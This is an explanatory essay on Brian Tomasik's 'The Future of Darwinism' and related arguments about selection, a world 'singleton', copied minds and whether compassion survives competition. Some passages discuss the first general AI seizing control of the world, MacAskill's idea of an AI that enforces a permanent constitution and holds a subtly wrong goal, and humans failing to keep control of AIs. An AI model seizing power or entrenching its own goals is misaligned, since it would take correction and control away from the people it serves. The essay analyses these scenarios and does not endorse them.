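# Brian Tomasik's "The Future of Darwinism" and natural selection among future AIs

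## What the essay says about selection, cooperation and the present age

Brian Tomasik's *The Future of Darwinism* is a short essay on whether competition among things that copy themselves will keep shaping the world or give way to deliberate central control. Tomasik is an American who writes about how to reduce suffering in people, wild animals and possible future minds. According to his biography on the Effective Altruism Forum, he did perhaps more than anyone else to found the field of wild animal welfare. He wrote the essay in November 2013 and last revised it substantially in September 2017.

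Tomasik uses "Darwinism" to mean selection, the process by which variants that leave more copies, or last longer, come to make up more of a population. He concludes that selection recurs in physical, biological and social systems, often alongside a trend towards cooperation. He does not decide which of the two will determine the future. He thinks selection was the ultimate cause of all the suffering in the world so far, but that ending selection on a large scale would probably not end suffering. He bases these conclusions on a history that runs from chemistry to the present day, so they depend heavily on whether that history is right.

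### From snowballing to predators

Tomasik starts with physical processes that came before life, some of which lead to more of the same. For example, cosmic dust clumps into larger bodies, whose greater mass attracts more dust, until planets form. On the early Earth, some processes produced more processes of their own type, which is what he takes life to be. Anything that makes more of itself will fill the space it has unless something stops it.

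Selection also requires that copies sometimes differ from their originals, so that some versions copy themselves more efficiently, and that inputs such as space or energy run short. (A growing planet does not evolve because it leaves no copies that could differ from it.) Versions that are better at taking scarce inputs then become more common. Fitness here means only how fast a variant multiplies compared with its rivals.

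Predators and parasites follow from the same logic. Some variants don't just take resources from others but eat them or live off them. Not every organism can do this, because prey and hosts are limited. Most remain victims, since there is still room to replicate lower down the food chain, however grim life there may be. Much of Tomasik's pessimism about nature rests on the fact that organisms can multiply successfully without their lives going well.

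### How learning brought pain

Organisms with a fixed genetic script adapt to their surroundings only over generations, as the badly adapted die off. Learning let animals do some of this adapting within a single lifetime, and Tomasik traces the origin of pain to learning. He describes pain as a change in an animal's internal state that drives it to avoid similar conditions in future.

Animals have competing needs, so they must make trade-offs, such as enduring cold outside the burrow to reach food. Sophisticated trade-offs require an animal to combine information in new ways, and eventually to predict outcomes it has never experienced, such as a fall from a cliff. Abstract beliefs, which an animal can update and combine, improved those predictions. Tomasik thinks these abilities made organisms more conscious and so able to suffer consciously. When something bad happens, the mind fills with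 awareness of how bad it feels and with ideas for changing it. An animal that can imagine the fall can also dread it, and that dread is suffering even though it helps the animal avoid falling.

This is a sketch, and Tomasik offers no experiments to support it. The first step is the weakest, because a signal can steer behaviour without obviously hurting. Tomasik regards consciousness as a label for certain physical processes, not a further property, so he thinks that explaining the function leaves little else to explain. Readers who disagree will want an argument that he does not give here. If he is right, though, pain comes from learning and only indirectly from competition, which is one reason he doubts that ending competition would end suffering.

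### Cells, colonies and states

Tomasik argues that selection itself produced cooperation. He cites the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players meet repeatedly, each gains by cheating in any single round, and both do better over time if they cooperate. Organisms that returned favours tended to outcompete completely selfish neighbours. Language brought trade, negotiation and coalitions, which led to tribes, cities, nations and companies.

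His older examples are cells that joined into bodies and ants that live in colonies. Ants in a colony usually cooperate because they are kin, though in some "supercolonies" workers help queens to whom they are not closely related. Biologists call such steps major transitions. Bourke's *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* (2023) defines them as events in which previously independent individuals form a new, higher-level individual.

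For the step from cells to bodies Tomasik relies on the slime mould *Dictyostelium*, whose separate amoebae gather when food runs short and reproduce as a group. He presents this kind of banding together as the prevailing theory of how multicellular life arose. More recent biology disagrees. According to Howe, Rink and colleagues (2022), in *Multicellularity in animals*, complex bodies with several types of sterile cell evolved only where the daughter cells of a dividing cell stayed together. The reason lies in a condition known as Hamilton's rule. A gene for helping relatives spreads when

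r × b > c,

where c is the reproduction that the helper gives up, b is the extra reproduction that the relative gains, and r is their relatedness, the probability that the relative carries the same gene. Among clones r equals 1, so any sacrifice that gains the group more than it costs the helper can spread. In one slime mould species the average relatedness of gathering cells in the wild is 0.98. Even that small shortfall leaves room for cheats, which turn themselves into spores and leave other cells to form the sterile stalk.

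The correction weakens Tomasik's larger argument. The cells of the first bodies had almost no competing interests to set aside, while the citizens of a state have many, so the transition from cells to organisms is poor evidence that states will merge next.

Tomasik sees part of this difficulty. He suggests that states are to people somewhat as people are to their cells, but that states, unlike most bodies, contain strong ongoing competition. Firms compete over markets, politicians over office and individuals over status, and these conflicts drive what the state does. Bodies contain some competition too. He mentions neurons that may compete to form connections, and cancer is a clearer example. But a cancer normally dies with its host, as Howe and colleagues point out, so it has no time to build up complex adaptations. A company or political movement can outlive the state where it began and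 spread to others, which makes competition inside states a more lasting force than competition inside bodies.

Carmel (2023), in *Human societal development*, tried to measure how far the analogy holds by tracking the largest political unit of each period over the last 12,000 years. The size of that unit grew about ten-million-fold, from hundreds of people to more than a billion. The number of occupations rose from between two and four in Palaeolithic societies to several thousand today. Bodies and insect colonies also became larger and more specialised as they formed, but they began by dividing reproduction between breeders and sterile helpers, which no human society of any size has done. Carmel still proposes, as a hypothesis to test, that humanity is in the early stages of such a transition. The growth in scale, at least, is hard to dispute, and Tomasik asks whether it will continue until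 there is a world government. He cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's view that a "singleton", a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level, is more likely than not.

### Solving instead of trying

Tomasik argues that intelligence can replace trial and error, often by running the trials in imagination. A person imagines several actions, predicts the results and carries out only the best. This matters for central direction, which would change little if planners could find good policies only by letting many rivals compete.

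Sometimes even this is unnecessary. Suppose the task is to maximise his example function, f(x) = 2 + x − x². A searcher might try x = 0 and x = 1, which both give 2, then x = 2, which gives 0, and then values in between. Calculus gives the answer directly. The derivative, which measures the slope of the curve, is 1 − 2x. The slope is zero at a smooth peak, so x = 1/2 and f(1/2) = 2 + 1/2 − 1/4 = 2.25. The second derivative is −2 everywhere, so the curve always bends downwards and 2.25 must be the maximum.

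The example is an easy case because the formula is given in advance, and nobody has a formula for a good society. It still shows that competition among variants is not the only way to reach a well-adapted result.

### The age of spandrels

Tomasik writes that humans are still evolving, but slowly, and that genetic change does not drive the major developments of the present. Newer evidence qualifies this view but does not overturn it. Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026), in *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, found that selection has pushed many human genes in consistent directions. Bassi (2026), in *Humans Are Still Evolving*, puts the count at nearly 500 genetic variants and describes a bigger role for selection than researchers had thought. But Tomasik is comparing genetic change with technology and culture, which can remake a society within a generation,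 while gene frequencies shift over many generations.

Most of that culture does not help some people survive or reproduce better than others. From the standpoint of human evolution, scientific ideas, music, literature and social norms are roughly what biologists call spandrels, traits that exist as by-products of other traits and not because selection favoured them. Tomasik therefore calls the present an "age of spandrels", in which the future depends unusually heavily on quirks of how people feel and act. Selection still operates among memes, the ideas and habits that pass from mind to mind. Memes compete for attention and adapt to human tastes, pleasures and the desire for accurate beliefs.

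He allows for exceptions, such as religious rules on birth control, and some are large. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, cites figures of nine children for the average woman among the Hutterites, an Anabaptist sect, and about 20% higher reproductive fitness for Roman Catholic women than for women of other religions. A group with a 20% advantage per generation would grow almost ninefold relative to its neighbours in twelve generations if every child kept the parents' ways. Many children do not, which is one of the things that limit selection.

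Tomasik links his age of spandrels to the "dream time" of the economist Robin Hanson, who introduced the phrase in 2009 in *This is the Dream Time*, on his blog Overcoming Bias. Hanson means an era in which false beliefs and values that don't aid survival still steer history, and he gives several reasons to think we live in one. Wealth cushions people against their mistakes. Humans seem to have evolved to spend more on leisure, charity and morals in good times, when building up allies and reputation is the best way to prepare for bad times. By ancestral standards, the whole modern era is a very good time. Professional storytellers and advertisers also influence minds that evolved around campfires. Hanson calls the results delusions. Tomasik counts concern for the powerless among these results, so he has more reason than Hanson to regret their loss.

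Bostrom calls the underlying condition an evolutionary disequilibrium, in which inherited dispositions no longer match those that would maximise a person's offspring. A man who wanted as many children as possible would donate as much as he could to sperm banks. Few men do, because people want sex and want to raise children but have no great desire for reproductive success in the abstract. Bostrom thinks the gap would probably close if technology stood still, whether through a direct desire for descendants, an instinctive aversion to birth control, or a culture that prizes large families. Hanson firmly predicts the first of these in *On Evolved Values*, also on Overcoming Bias. He says that with enough further evolution, people's descendants will simply know that they value having more descendants.

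### How the dream time could end

Tomasik refers to "Hanson's Malthusian scenario" as a way in which selection might return, but does not spell it out. The name comes from Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that when population can outgrow the economy, wages fall to near subsistence. The last two centuries went the other way. Bostrom explains this by two brakes on population, the weak desire for children and the slowness of human reproduction, and both would fail if people could "upload", that is, scan a brain and run it as software. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, had already worked through the economics:

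1. Copying an upload is quick, and the copy needs no upbringing or training. It can start work at once.
2. Some uploads agree to it. Hanson imagines a contract lawyer who accepts a copy as long as the copy could earn enough to find life worth living. A lender can pay for the hardware and recover the money from the copy's wages.
3. The population then grows as fast as factories can build computers and borrowers can find funds. Bostrom suggests a doubling time of days or less, which no economy could match.
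4. Wages in each trade fall towards the lowest that any such upload will accept. A few willing minds are enough, since they can fill the whole market with copies.
5. Copying slows only when new copies could no longer cover their own costs, which is to say at subsistence.

Hanson, as quoted by Econlib (2009), put median world income at roughly five times subsistence. Suppose, using invented growth rates, that the economy doubled every year, far faster than any economy has grown, while the population of uploads doubled every ten days. Starting from Hanson's figure, average income would fall to subsistence in about 24 days. Expanding into space would not help for long, because even expansion at the speed of light would increase the available resources only as a power of time, while the population would grow exponentially. The same arithmetic applies to AI programs, which can be copied just as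 easily. Dan Hendrycks made a similar argument centred on AIs in 2023.

Hanson also has a slower version that needs no uploads. Groups such as the Hutterites already grow much faster than their neighbours and could in time outgrow the economy. The economy cannot stay ahead forever. Even if income doubled only once a century, it would multiply by about 10^3000 in a million years, and the galaxy has only about 10^70 atoms. Culture has kept birth rates low in rich countries and may continue to do so, but Hanson replies that openness to ideas from outside the family can itself pass from parent to child, so selection should eventually favour people who resist the ideas that lead to small families.

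The version with copied minds is more persuasive. A critic at Econlib calls the Malthusian model a "colossal failure" for biological humans but grants that it would finally hold once minds can be copied like software. Both versions assume that nobody restricts reproduction, a condition Hanson states when he writes that incomes fall "unless strong central controls prevent it".

If the scenario is right, Tomasik expects humane concern for the powerless to fade, and to look in retrospect like an anomaly between two very long periods of egoism. Low income alone would not cause this. Poor people can be kind, and Hanson expected his subsistence-level descendants to be "basically happy", although near the post's fifteenth anniversary he conceded on Overcoming Bias that he had not thought much about how painful a return of selection might be. Tomasik's forecast also needs the premise that compassion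 uses up resources and brings nothing back. Hanson's 1994 paper comes close to supplying this premise. He expects selection among uploads to favour whatever brings a lineage the greatest long-term return, and to eliminate spending on "frills" that brings no return. Help for an animal or a simple digital mind, which can never return the favour, looks like such a frill, unless those who care about these beings also plan far enough ahead to keep their share of the resources.

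## Whether a single world authority would end selection, and suffering with it

Hanson forecasts subsistence incomes except in a world with strong central controls. The singleton is the most general form of such control. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines it by its ability to prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy and to control the main features of its domain, such as taxes and the division of territory. A democratic world government would qualify, as would a world dictatorship, a superintelligent machine or even a moral code that its followers enforce on everyone else. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent colonies existed in space. All singletons can solve global coordination problems, in which each party does what is best for itself and all of them dislike the result.

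Tomasik describes two ways a singleton could form. States might keep integrating, building on bodies such as the UN and the World Trade Organization, or the first general AI might take control of the whole world, which no single organism has ever been able to do. He adds that several AIs might compete instead, in which case selection could continue among them.

To argue that a singleton could form politically, Bostrom extrapolates from the long growth in the size of political units. Guive Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, accepts the trend but notes that no state has ever ruled the whole world. Bostrom expects lie detection and surveillance to make a singleton easier to form, and cryptography to make some kinds harder. He thinks a singleton is more likely than not, but presents this as a personal judgement.

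### Bostrom's case for a singleton

Bostrom does not predict in his 2004 paper that competition will end badly. He thinks there is no strong reason to assume that it will or that it won't. He argues that if it would, only a singleton could prevent it:

1. Agents differ in how much they will sacrifice for growth, and those who sacrifice most gain resources fastest.
2. The traits that win may not be the ones that make life worth living.
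3. If only some agents hold back, the rest outgrow them.
4. That leaves two remedies: stop the harmful variants from arising, or change what is fit so that valuable ways of life can also thrive.
5. The first remedy is not enough by itself.
6. The second is costly, and outside rivals will exploit the cost. Only a power without outside rivals can keep it up.

Bostrom supports the second step with two scenarios. In the first, the "mindless outsourcers", uploaded minds can be split into modules. An upload rents a module that does arithmetic better than it can, then another for language, and finally an "executive" module to run its personal life. Uploads that do everything themselves are outcompeted. The most efficient combination of modules may not be conscious, so the result could be a rich and brilliant society in which no one is conscious. In the second scenario, "all work and no fun", minds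 stay conscious, but selection favors a life of endless drudgery.

Play and art might survive as resource-intensive displays of ability, like the peacock's tail. Bostrom is sceptical, because minds that reproduce by copying have no mates to attract, and an auditor could inspect a mind directly with fewer resources.

He treats both scenarios as disasters, but they differ greatly in how much suffering they contain, since a society of unconscious modules contains none. The drudges are probably the worse outcome for someone like Tomasik, whose main concern is suffering.

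The first remedy would take more than preventing copying errors, which error-correcting codes can almost eliminate from digital copies. New traits also appear when minds learn, enhance themselves or combine modules, and a society that blocked all of this would stop changing. Some people alive today would also happily copy themselves without limit and give up leisure to do it, and perfect copying would preserve those preferences.

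The second remedy is to change the rewards. A government could tax outsourcing and subsidise minds that keep a full range of interests. Bostrom prefers this to a ban because unconscious workers could be very useful. He doubts that a free market would preserve such full-range minds without intervention. Powerful agents might rob the others, values might drift, and people who want these minds to exist in the far future might each leave someone else to pay for them.

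Suppose that one country adopts this policy and its rivals do not. Even if selection within the country favours the minds the policy is meant to favour, selection among countries favours the rivals. Suppose, for example, that two equally rich powers grow at 3% and 2% a year, the slower one because it pays for the policy. After 500 years the faster power would be about 131 times as rich as the other. The same thing could happen much sooner in a population of uploads. A government that foresaw this might abandon the policy at once.

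### Treaties and strong defences

A country with a tiny share of the world's wealth can still survive. Assadi notes that North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, yet its nuclear weapons and the artillery aimed at Seoul give it far more influence than its economy alone would. This is one reason he does not treat world government as the only safeguard.

Assadi worries about an "evolutionary future", in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. His historical example is farming, which fed more people from the same land than foraging did. Farmers therefore won the fights over territory, even though early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than foragers. He says that a world government, strong multilateral coordination, or a strong defensive advantage could prevent such a future.

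Coordination sometimes works without a ruler. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, divided their waters into numbered spots, drew lots for them and moved along one spot each day. They policed the system themselves, which was easy because anyone who cheated had to fish in somebody else's spot. Agreements between armed states are harder to keep. If two states agree that one has a 60% chance of winning a war, they could give it 60% of the disputed territory without fighting. But the territory would make that state stronger, and nothing would stop it from demanding more.

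Assadi considers remedies such as money held in escrow, or robots that both sides build to enforce the treaty, but the robots would have to be trustworthy. In a 2015 programming contest based on a disarmament scenario, the winning entry was inspection software that looked legitimate to expert judges but could accept an object with very little fissile material as a warhead.

In *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that better treaties still would not restrain every agent. Both sides in an arms race lose by it, so both have a reason to stop. But agents that value only growing and consuming resources as fast as possible, which he calls "locusts", have no reason to agree to slow down. Others would have to stop them from arising or from becoming powerful.

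A treaty system strong enough to do that might well count as a singleton, since Bostrom includes stable alliances in his definition. He and Assadi disagree less on this point than they seem to. A strong defensive advantage is more clearly an alternative to a singleton. It makes protecting resources so much easier than seizing them that a society can ignore its competitors. Some hunter-gatherers on remote islands, perhaps including the Andamanese, kept their way of life because farmers could not reach them.

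Space might offer similar protection, but Assadi is unsure. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, he considers the idea that defenders could see attackers coming from far away, and replies that a fairly small projectile moving fast enough could badly damage a planet. Defence also protects only what somebody already holds. Even if violence were impossible, he says, the agents most obsessed with grabbing stars might end up with most of them. Bostrom's claim that only a singleton would suffice therefore seems too strong if the aim is for some worthwhile societies to survive, but more plausible if the aim is to stop whoever expands fastest from taking most of the unclaimed universe.

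Assadi combines his three conditions into a lower bound:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

Tomasik gives no probabilities, so the numbers here are illustrative. If the three factors are 0.6, 0.7 and 0.5, the upper bound is 0.21. The true figure could be lower, because a condition can hold and still fail to help. For example, a world government might last a million years and then break up. The calculation also assumes that humanity survives and keeps control of its AIs. If the chance of that is 80%, the bound falls to about 0.17.

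The formula is most useful as a check on confidence. Someone who accepts the first two figures but puts the chance of an evolutionary future below 1% must be almost 98% sure of a strong defensive advantage. The bound assumes that unchecked competition always leads to an outcome that almost no one would have chosen. Assadi says he cannot see how else it would go, but he allows that an unchosen outcome could turn out well by coincidence.

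### Whether a singleton could keep control

A world state would presumably contain the same internal competition that Tomasik sees in existing states. Bostrom agrees that a singleton could fall to challengers from within. He argues that it would have to manage selection among its inhabitants, for example by taxing different types of agent differently and banning the most dangerous. It could allow experiments and step in later if they went wrong. Unlike a local power, it could do this without giving an outside rival an advantage. This is a good answer to the problem of economic competition, but it is less convincing about the officials who set the taxes, because they compete too, and a faction that captured the government could rewrite the rules.

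Distance makes control harder, but Bostrom suggests that a singleton could send out only colonists who want to obey its basic laws, including a law that their descendants must share this desire. Checks would improve with technology, so the probability of defection would approach zero.

That is not quite enough, because the probability must also fall quickly. Suppose the chance of a defection is 1/2 in the first generation of colonies, 1/3 in the second, 1/4 in the third and so on. The chance that nobody has defected after 99 generations is then

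1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × 99/100 = 1/100,

and it keeps shrinking towards zero. If the chances are instead 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the probability of lasting obedience never drops below one half. Bostrom's proposal needs something like the second pattern. He adds that a singleton could put off wide expansion until it had the technology to stay stable.

In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the fourth essay in his Forethought series *Better Futures*, the philosopher William MacAskill describes how such control might work. A dominant power that wants to make a constitution permanent could train a general AI whose goal is to enforce it, and give that AI authority over the police and the army. The power would store copies of the AI in several places and periodically reload the original to check that later versions had kept the same goal. Two countries could enforce a treaty in the same way, so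 the method does not require a world government.

MacAskill also thinks that a regime that is secure for ten years could use that time to secure the next twenty, and then the next forty. Death, rebellion and new technology have upset earlier regimes, and he expects advanced AI to weaken all three threats. If power became concentrated, competition between countries might stop as well. But the plan depends on the original AI having the right goal. An AI would preserve a subtly wrong goal just as faithfully, and comparing later versions with the original would not reveal the mistake.

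In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson objects that even a power that dominated Earth for a very long time would face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years. Carlsmith suspects that life is so rare that there may be no aliens within reach. If Hanson is right, a singleton would delay selection for a long time but not end it.

### Whether suffering would end too

Even a lasting singleton might not reduce suffering. Tomasik thinks this depends on what it builds. People might simulate Darwinian life and so repeat the misery of Earth's past on an astronomical scale. In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, Tomasik (2011) suggests that a superintelligence might simulate evolution on vast numbers of planets to learn what kinds of aliens exist. Many of the simulated animals would die in pain soon after birth.

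Tomasik's second doubt follows from his account of pain as a product of learning. Minds that face no competitors might still need to learn quickly, and so might suffer. If that account is right, a peaceful, well-governed world could contain enormous numbers of suffering programs.

Tomasik also sees reasons for hope. Under a single world authority, fewer resources would go into wasteful conflict, leaving more room for exchanges that benefit both sides. Without competitors, minds would also be under less pressure to learn as efficiently as possible. If a gentler way of learning were slower, competing developers might be unable to use it without falling behind, while a single authority could require it everywhere. On balance, Tomasik says he would be "more sanguine about a future without Darwinism", though he expects it to be far from ideal.

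Tomasik is more pessimistic about space colonisation, which he gives about a 70% chance of causing more suffering than it prevents, not counting happiness. Life on a planet captures only a tiny fraction of its star's energy, and the rest could run far more minds. If, to use invented figures, the number of minds rose a thousandfold and average suffering per mind fell by 99%, total suffering would still be ten times as great.

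This is a stronger argument against expansion than against a singleton. Competing colonists would also fill space, but a singleton could stop expansion everywhere, which no single colonist could do.

Carlsmith raises the possibility that any sufficiently intelligent, self-reflective mind would be conscious, in which case even extreme competition would not remove consciousness. He offers this as a reason to think a locust world might be less bleak than people fear. For someone chiefly worried about suffering, it is a reason to fear that world more, because it would make Bostrom's unconscious society unlikely and his drudges more likely.

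All this supports Tomasik's guarded preference for a singleton, but Bostrom warns that if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilisation goes bad, with no better-run neighbour to copy or flee to. MacAskill thinks that the people most likely to become world dictators are also more likely than average to be sadistic or psychopathic, and might torture their enemies for entertainment. A singleton would reduce suffering only if those who controlled it cared about beings with no power over them, and much of the struggle for control might take place under competition.

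## Whether competition would remove compassion

Tomasik distinguishes reciprocal altruism, which is help for those who can repay it, from compassion for the powerless. He expects reciprocal altruism to persist and even intensify among powerful agents, because cooperation makes them more successful. He thinks it is unclear whether compassion will last for beings that can offer nothing in return, such as animals or "suffering subroutines", parts of future programs that might be able to suffer.

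A simple condition shows the difference. If a favour costs c, a returned favour is worth b, and the chance of getting one back is p, then helping pays when

p × b > c.

Between trading partners who expect to deal with each other for years, p can be close to 1. For a battery hen it is zero, so even a small effort to help the hen brings no direct return. The helper might still benefit indirectly if onlookers prefer kind allies, which is roughly how Hanson explains charity. But minds that could inspect one another directly, as Bostrom imagines, would have little need to judge an ally's reliability by how it treats hens.

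### Lorries and rats

Tomasik illustrates the pessimistic view with a 2016 comic by Zach Weinersmith (transcribed on SMBC Wiki as *self-driving-car-ethics*). Two self-driving cars with five passengers each are about to hit a man, and each can avoid him only by swerving off a cliff. One car is utilitarian and aims for the best overall outcome, while the other follows a strict rule against killing. As each tries to work out what the other will do, a "Nietzschean tractor-trailer" that values only power speeds through and crushes them both. This keeps happening until no vehicles with gentler ethics survive. The comic ends with the humans fairly content, because they don't miss commuting.

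Scott Alexander's *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) makes the general argument by describing "multipolar traps", in which competitors can gain an edge by sacrificing something else they value. Those who make the sacrifice prosper, and the rest must copy them or disappear. Everyone ends up in about the same relative position as before, but without the thing they sacrificed. In one of his examples, rats on an island multiply until food runs short. One sect gives up art to spend more time looking for food, and after some generations no rat makes art. Alexander thinks that spare resources, physical limits and coordination restrain such traps today, and that technology will weaken all three.

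*Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply to the essay, calls this too pessimistic and argues that niceness can win if people are 95% selfish instead of 100%. That may well describe people now, but Alexander's example of the rats raises the separate question of whether the unselfish 5% would survive if it put those who had it at a disadvantage.

A better reply, from the comic, is that the lorry wins because it is heavy and does not stop, and an altruist could build one too.

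### Christiano's argument from patience

Paul Christiano, now best known for his research on AI alignment, argued in 2013 that selection does not favour selfishness as such, because any agent with goals for the distant future, whatever they are, has reason to survive, gather resources and defend itself now. In his example, if a rival were filling the universe with copies of himself, an altruist who wanted to fill it with happy people would expand too, or join with others to stop the rival, and use the resources to make people happy later.

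History seems to count against the idea that compassion could survive competition, since selfish creatures have done well. Christiano attributes their success to poor planning and poor copying of values. Animals follow drives rather than reasoning backwards from distant goals, so the ones that multiplied were those whose drives happened to make them multiply. Similarly, an organisation that values growth for its own sake grows easily, while one that wants growth only as a means struggles to pursue it without compromising its purpose. Values are also copied poorly between generations, because children differ greatly from their parents and a foundation that hires new staff slowly takes on the values of the people it can hire. Selection can do little to spread far-sighted kindness if those who have it cannot reliably pass it on.

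Future organisations or machines might overcome both obstacles by planning well and building successors that share their values. Christiano thinks selection would then favour those who care most about the distant future, but would otherwise not discriminate between values. For example, patient investors accumulate more wealth, and people who care about the future may have more children to influence it. Narrow self-interest would die out because people who care mainly about their own near future have little reason to keep power beyond it.

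Finally, Tomasik considered what patient people want. Most people's preferences today concern their own near future, so he expected the long-term preferences that remain to resemble the moral views people profess. He guessed that a mixture of humanity's long-term preferences would be perhaps 10 times worse than his own values, but probably not 1,000 times worse. On balance, he expected the future to be much more altruistic than the present.

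This step has the least support. Christiano admits he was judging mostly from academics and intellectuals. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* points out that people who all value health, wealth and autonomy may not share deeper values, because those goods are useful for many different goals. For example, two groups that both want wealth may want to do opposite things with a galaxy.

Christiano also thought that altruists would create most of the world's value even with 1% of its resources, since few other people would try to create large, happy populations. This is less comforting for someone mainly concerned with suffering, because the altruists could not stop others from causing suffering with the remaining 99% unless they could persuade, pay or force them.

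### Eudaimonians and Locusts

Carl Shulman, whom both Christiano and Tomasik cite, made a similar argument about space colonisation in 2012. He imagines two neighbouring civilisations that begin to spread through an otherwise empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people leading rich, happy lives. The Locusts, like Carlsmith's agents of the same name, want only to expand as fast as possible. Shulman argues that the Eudaimonians would compete almost equally well, because they could travel at nearly full speed until they reached the most distant galaxies and only then start building the societies they want.

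Their probes would have to carry instructions for that later stage. But any self-copying probe must already carry an AI and a vast library of technical data, so the instructions might increase its stored data by only one part in a billion. Most of its mass would be engines, fuel and machinery. Shulman supposes that the extra load would slow the probe by one part in a trillion. While the Locusts travelled 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would fall behind by

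10,000,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000,000,000 = 0.01 light-years,

a distance that light crosses in under four days. Meteorite impacts and uneven distances between stars would matter far more.

The result requires a finite race. Over a trillion trillion light-years, the same handicap would leave the Eudaimonians a trillion light-years behind, and the Locusts would enclose them. The expansion of the universe prevents this by leaving only galaxies within some billions of light-years in reach. The instructions must also survive copying, and Shulman relies on redundant copies and error-correcting codes for this. Finally, the Eudaimonians must restrain themselves until the race is nearly over. One commenter replied that this takes a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience.

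Another commenter worried that mutant probes might arise at the frontier and spread faster than the originals, and that settlers might have to use everything they captured to defend it. Shulman replied that stars are far apart, and that settlers who feared attack could at least use their resources quickly. Error-correcting codes would only partly prevent mutation, since minds also change as they learn.

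Carlsmith raises a more serious difficulty, which is that Locusts might burn most of a galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner. If this made them 1% faster, as Carlsmith imagines, they would be 100 million light-years ahead after 10 billion light-years, compared with Shulman's hundredth of a light-year. Shulman's Eudaimonians would also burn resources as long as they gained more than they burned, and he expects such gains to shrink as empty space runs out. But the Locusts would keep burning resources even when this destroyed more than it secured.

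How much this matters depends on the physics of space travel and war, which nobody understands well. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk estimated about an 80% chance that defenders would have the advantage in space, and so thought that leaving locusts unchecked might lose about 20% of the future's value. The commenter conceded that the most efficient large structures in space might be easy targets.

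### When kindness cannot wait

*The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) later named the general idea and applied it to AI. The assumption is that for any strategy an AI with the wrong values could use to gain influence over the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an equivalent one. In the comments, Wei Dai objected that people might be unable to copy a subtle strategy because they didn't understand it.

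Carlsmith adds cases in which good agents understand the strategy but cannot use it. They may refuse to lie or steal when their rivals are willing to, or they may have frail humans to protect. The most important case for compassion is one in which the winning strategy itself causes suffering. An altruist can put off buying better cages for hens and invest the money instead. But if the most productive workers were programs that suffer, an altruist could match the competition only by running them, and that suffering would be real even if the profits later paid for something good.

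Carlsmith admits that he made his task easier by choosing the rivals from among all possible value systems. The actual competitors might not include any locusts, and some might have scruples of their own. He still thinks the assumption may well be false in important ways.

### Saving and kindness

Even where the assumption holds, it doesn't favour altruists. Suppose, with invented figures, that two people start with equal fortunes that earn 5% a year. The saver reinvests everything. The spender uses most of her income, so her fortune grows by only 1% a year. After 100 years the saver's fortune has multiplied by 1.05^100, or about 131.5, and the spender's by 1.01^100, or about 2.7. The saver's share of the total is

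131.5 ÷ (131.5 + 2.7) ≈ 98%.

The calculation is the same whatever the saver wants the money for. He might be saving to help animals in the year 3000, or he might be an egoist who expects to live for a very long time. A firm that reinvested everything just to grow would do equally well. The process selects for saving rather than kindness. It also works against one common kind of compassion, because people who give their money to whoever needs it at the time lose influence to egoists who save.

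Tomasik accepts that compassion may not disappear entirely, because some altruists will plan ahead and fight for power as hard as anyone. But he expects selection to remove much of today's altruism, which comes from spandrel emotions (by-products of evolution) rather than long-range plans. He also expects altruists to remain a minority, because companies and states can be strategic too. Companies and wealthy people already have strong influence over government, and he doesn't see how thinking about outcomes a million years away would help anyone displace them.

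He also doubts that self-interest would die out. An egoist who might live for billions of years has as much reason as any altruist to care about events millions of years from now.

Tomasik expects general AI to give far-sighted altruists only a modest advantage. Those who shape it early could gain disproportionate influence, but he expects rich egoists to invest in AI companies and try to influence the systems' values too. He adds that the US military takes an active interest in the technology and plans well ahead.

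Tomasik also distrusts such theoretical arguments for dramatic change. He says they can be flimsy and that it is often easy to devise convincing ones for opposite conclusions. He therefore starts from the present and guesses that the balance between egoists and altruists in the far future might roughly resemble that among today's elites. A few powerful people are fairly altruistic (he names Bill Gates and Bernie Sanders), and many are mildly altruistic but mostly self-serving.

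Tomasik's objections to Christiano are stronger than this estimate. They show that patience need not favour altruists, but not how many altruists would remain. Using today's elites as a baseline also fits poorly with his description of the present as an age of spandrels. If selection is unusually weak now, today's elites may be a poor guide to who would hold power once selection grew stronger.

### Fanatics can be patient too

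In *Should we expect the future to be good?* (2024), Neil Crawford breaks Christiano's argument into three premises and disputes each one. The premises are that people who care about the distant future will have the most influence over it, that their values are reasonably good, and that they would succeed in making the future go well.

To test the premise about values, Crawford uses the replicator equation, a standard model of how the make-up of a population changes:

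dx/dt = x × (f − f̄)

Here x is a group's share of the population, f is the rate at which the group spreads, and f̄ is the population's average rate. A group's share grows only while the group spreads faster than average. Suppose far-sighted altruists start as 1% of the population and spread at a rate of 1.5, while everyone else spreads at a rate of 1. The altruists reach 10% after five units of time and 60% after ten.

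Crawford then adds a group of fanatics, who also care intensely about the future but want something terrible. They start at 0.2% and spread at a rate of 1.8. The altruists' share still grows at first, because the average rate is close to 1. As the fanatics multiply, the average rises past the altruists' rate of 1.5, so the altruists' share peaks at just over 20% and then declines while the fanatics' share keeps growing.

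The rates are invented, and Crawford admits that no fanatical group is likely to stay ahead permanently. In another version, altruists overtake several fanatical groups that take turns spreading quickly. The model shows that caring about the future is not enough to prevail, since another far-sighted group may spread faster. Crawford notes that fanatical movements have grown quickly in times of fear, and that fanatics are more willing to seize power ruthlessly. But altruists may reason better and compromise more easily, which would give each of them more influence.

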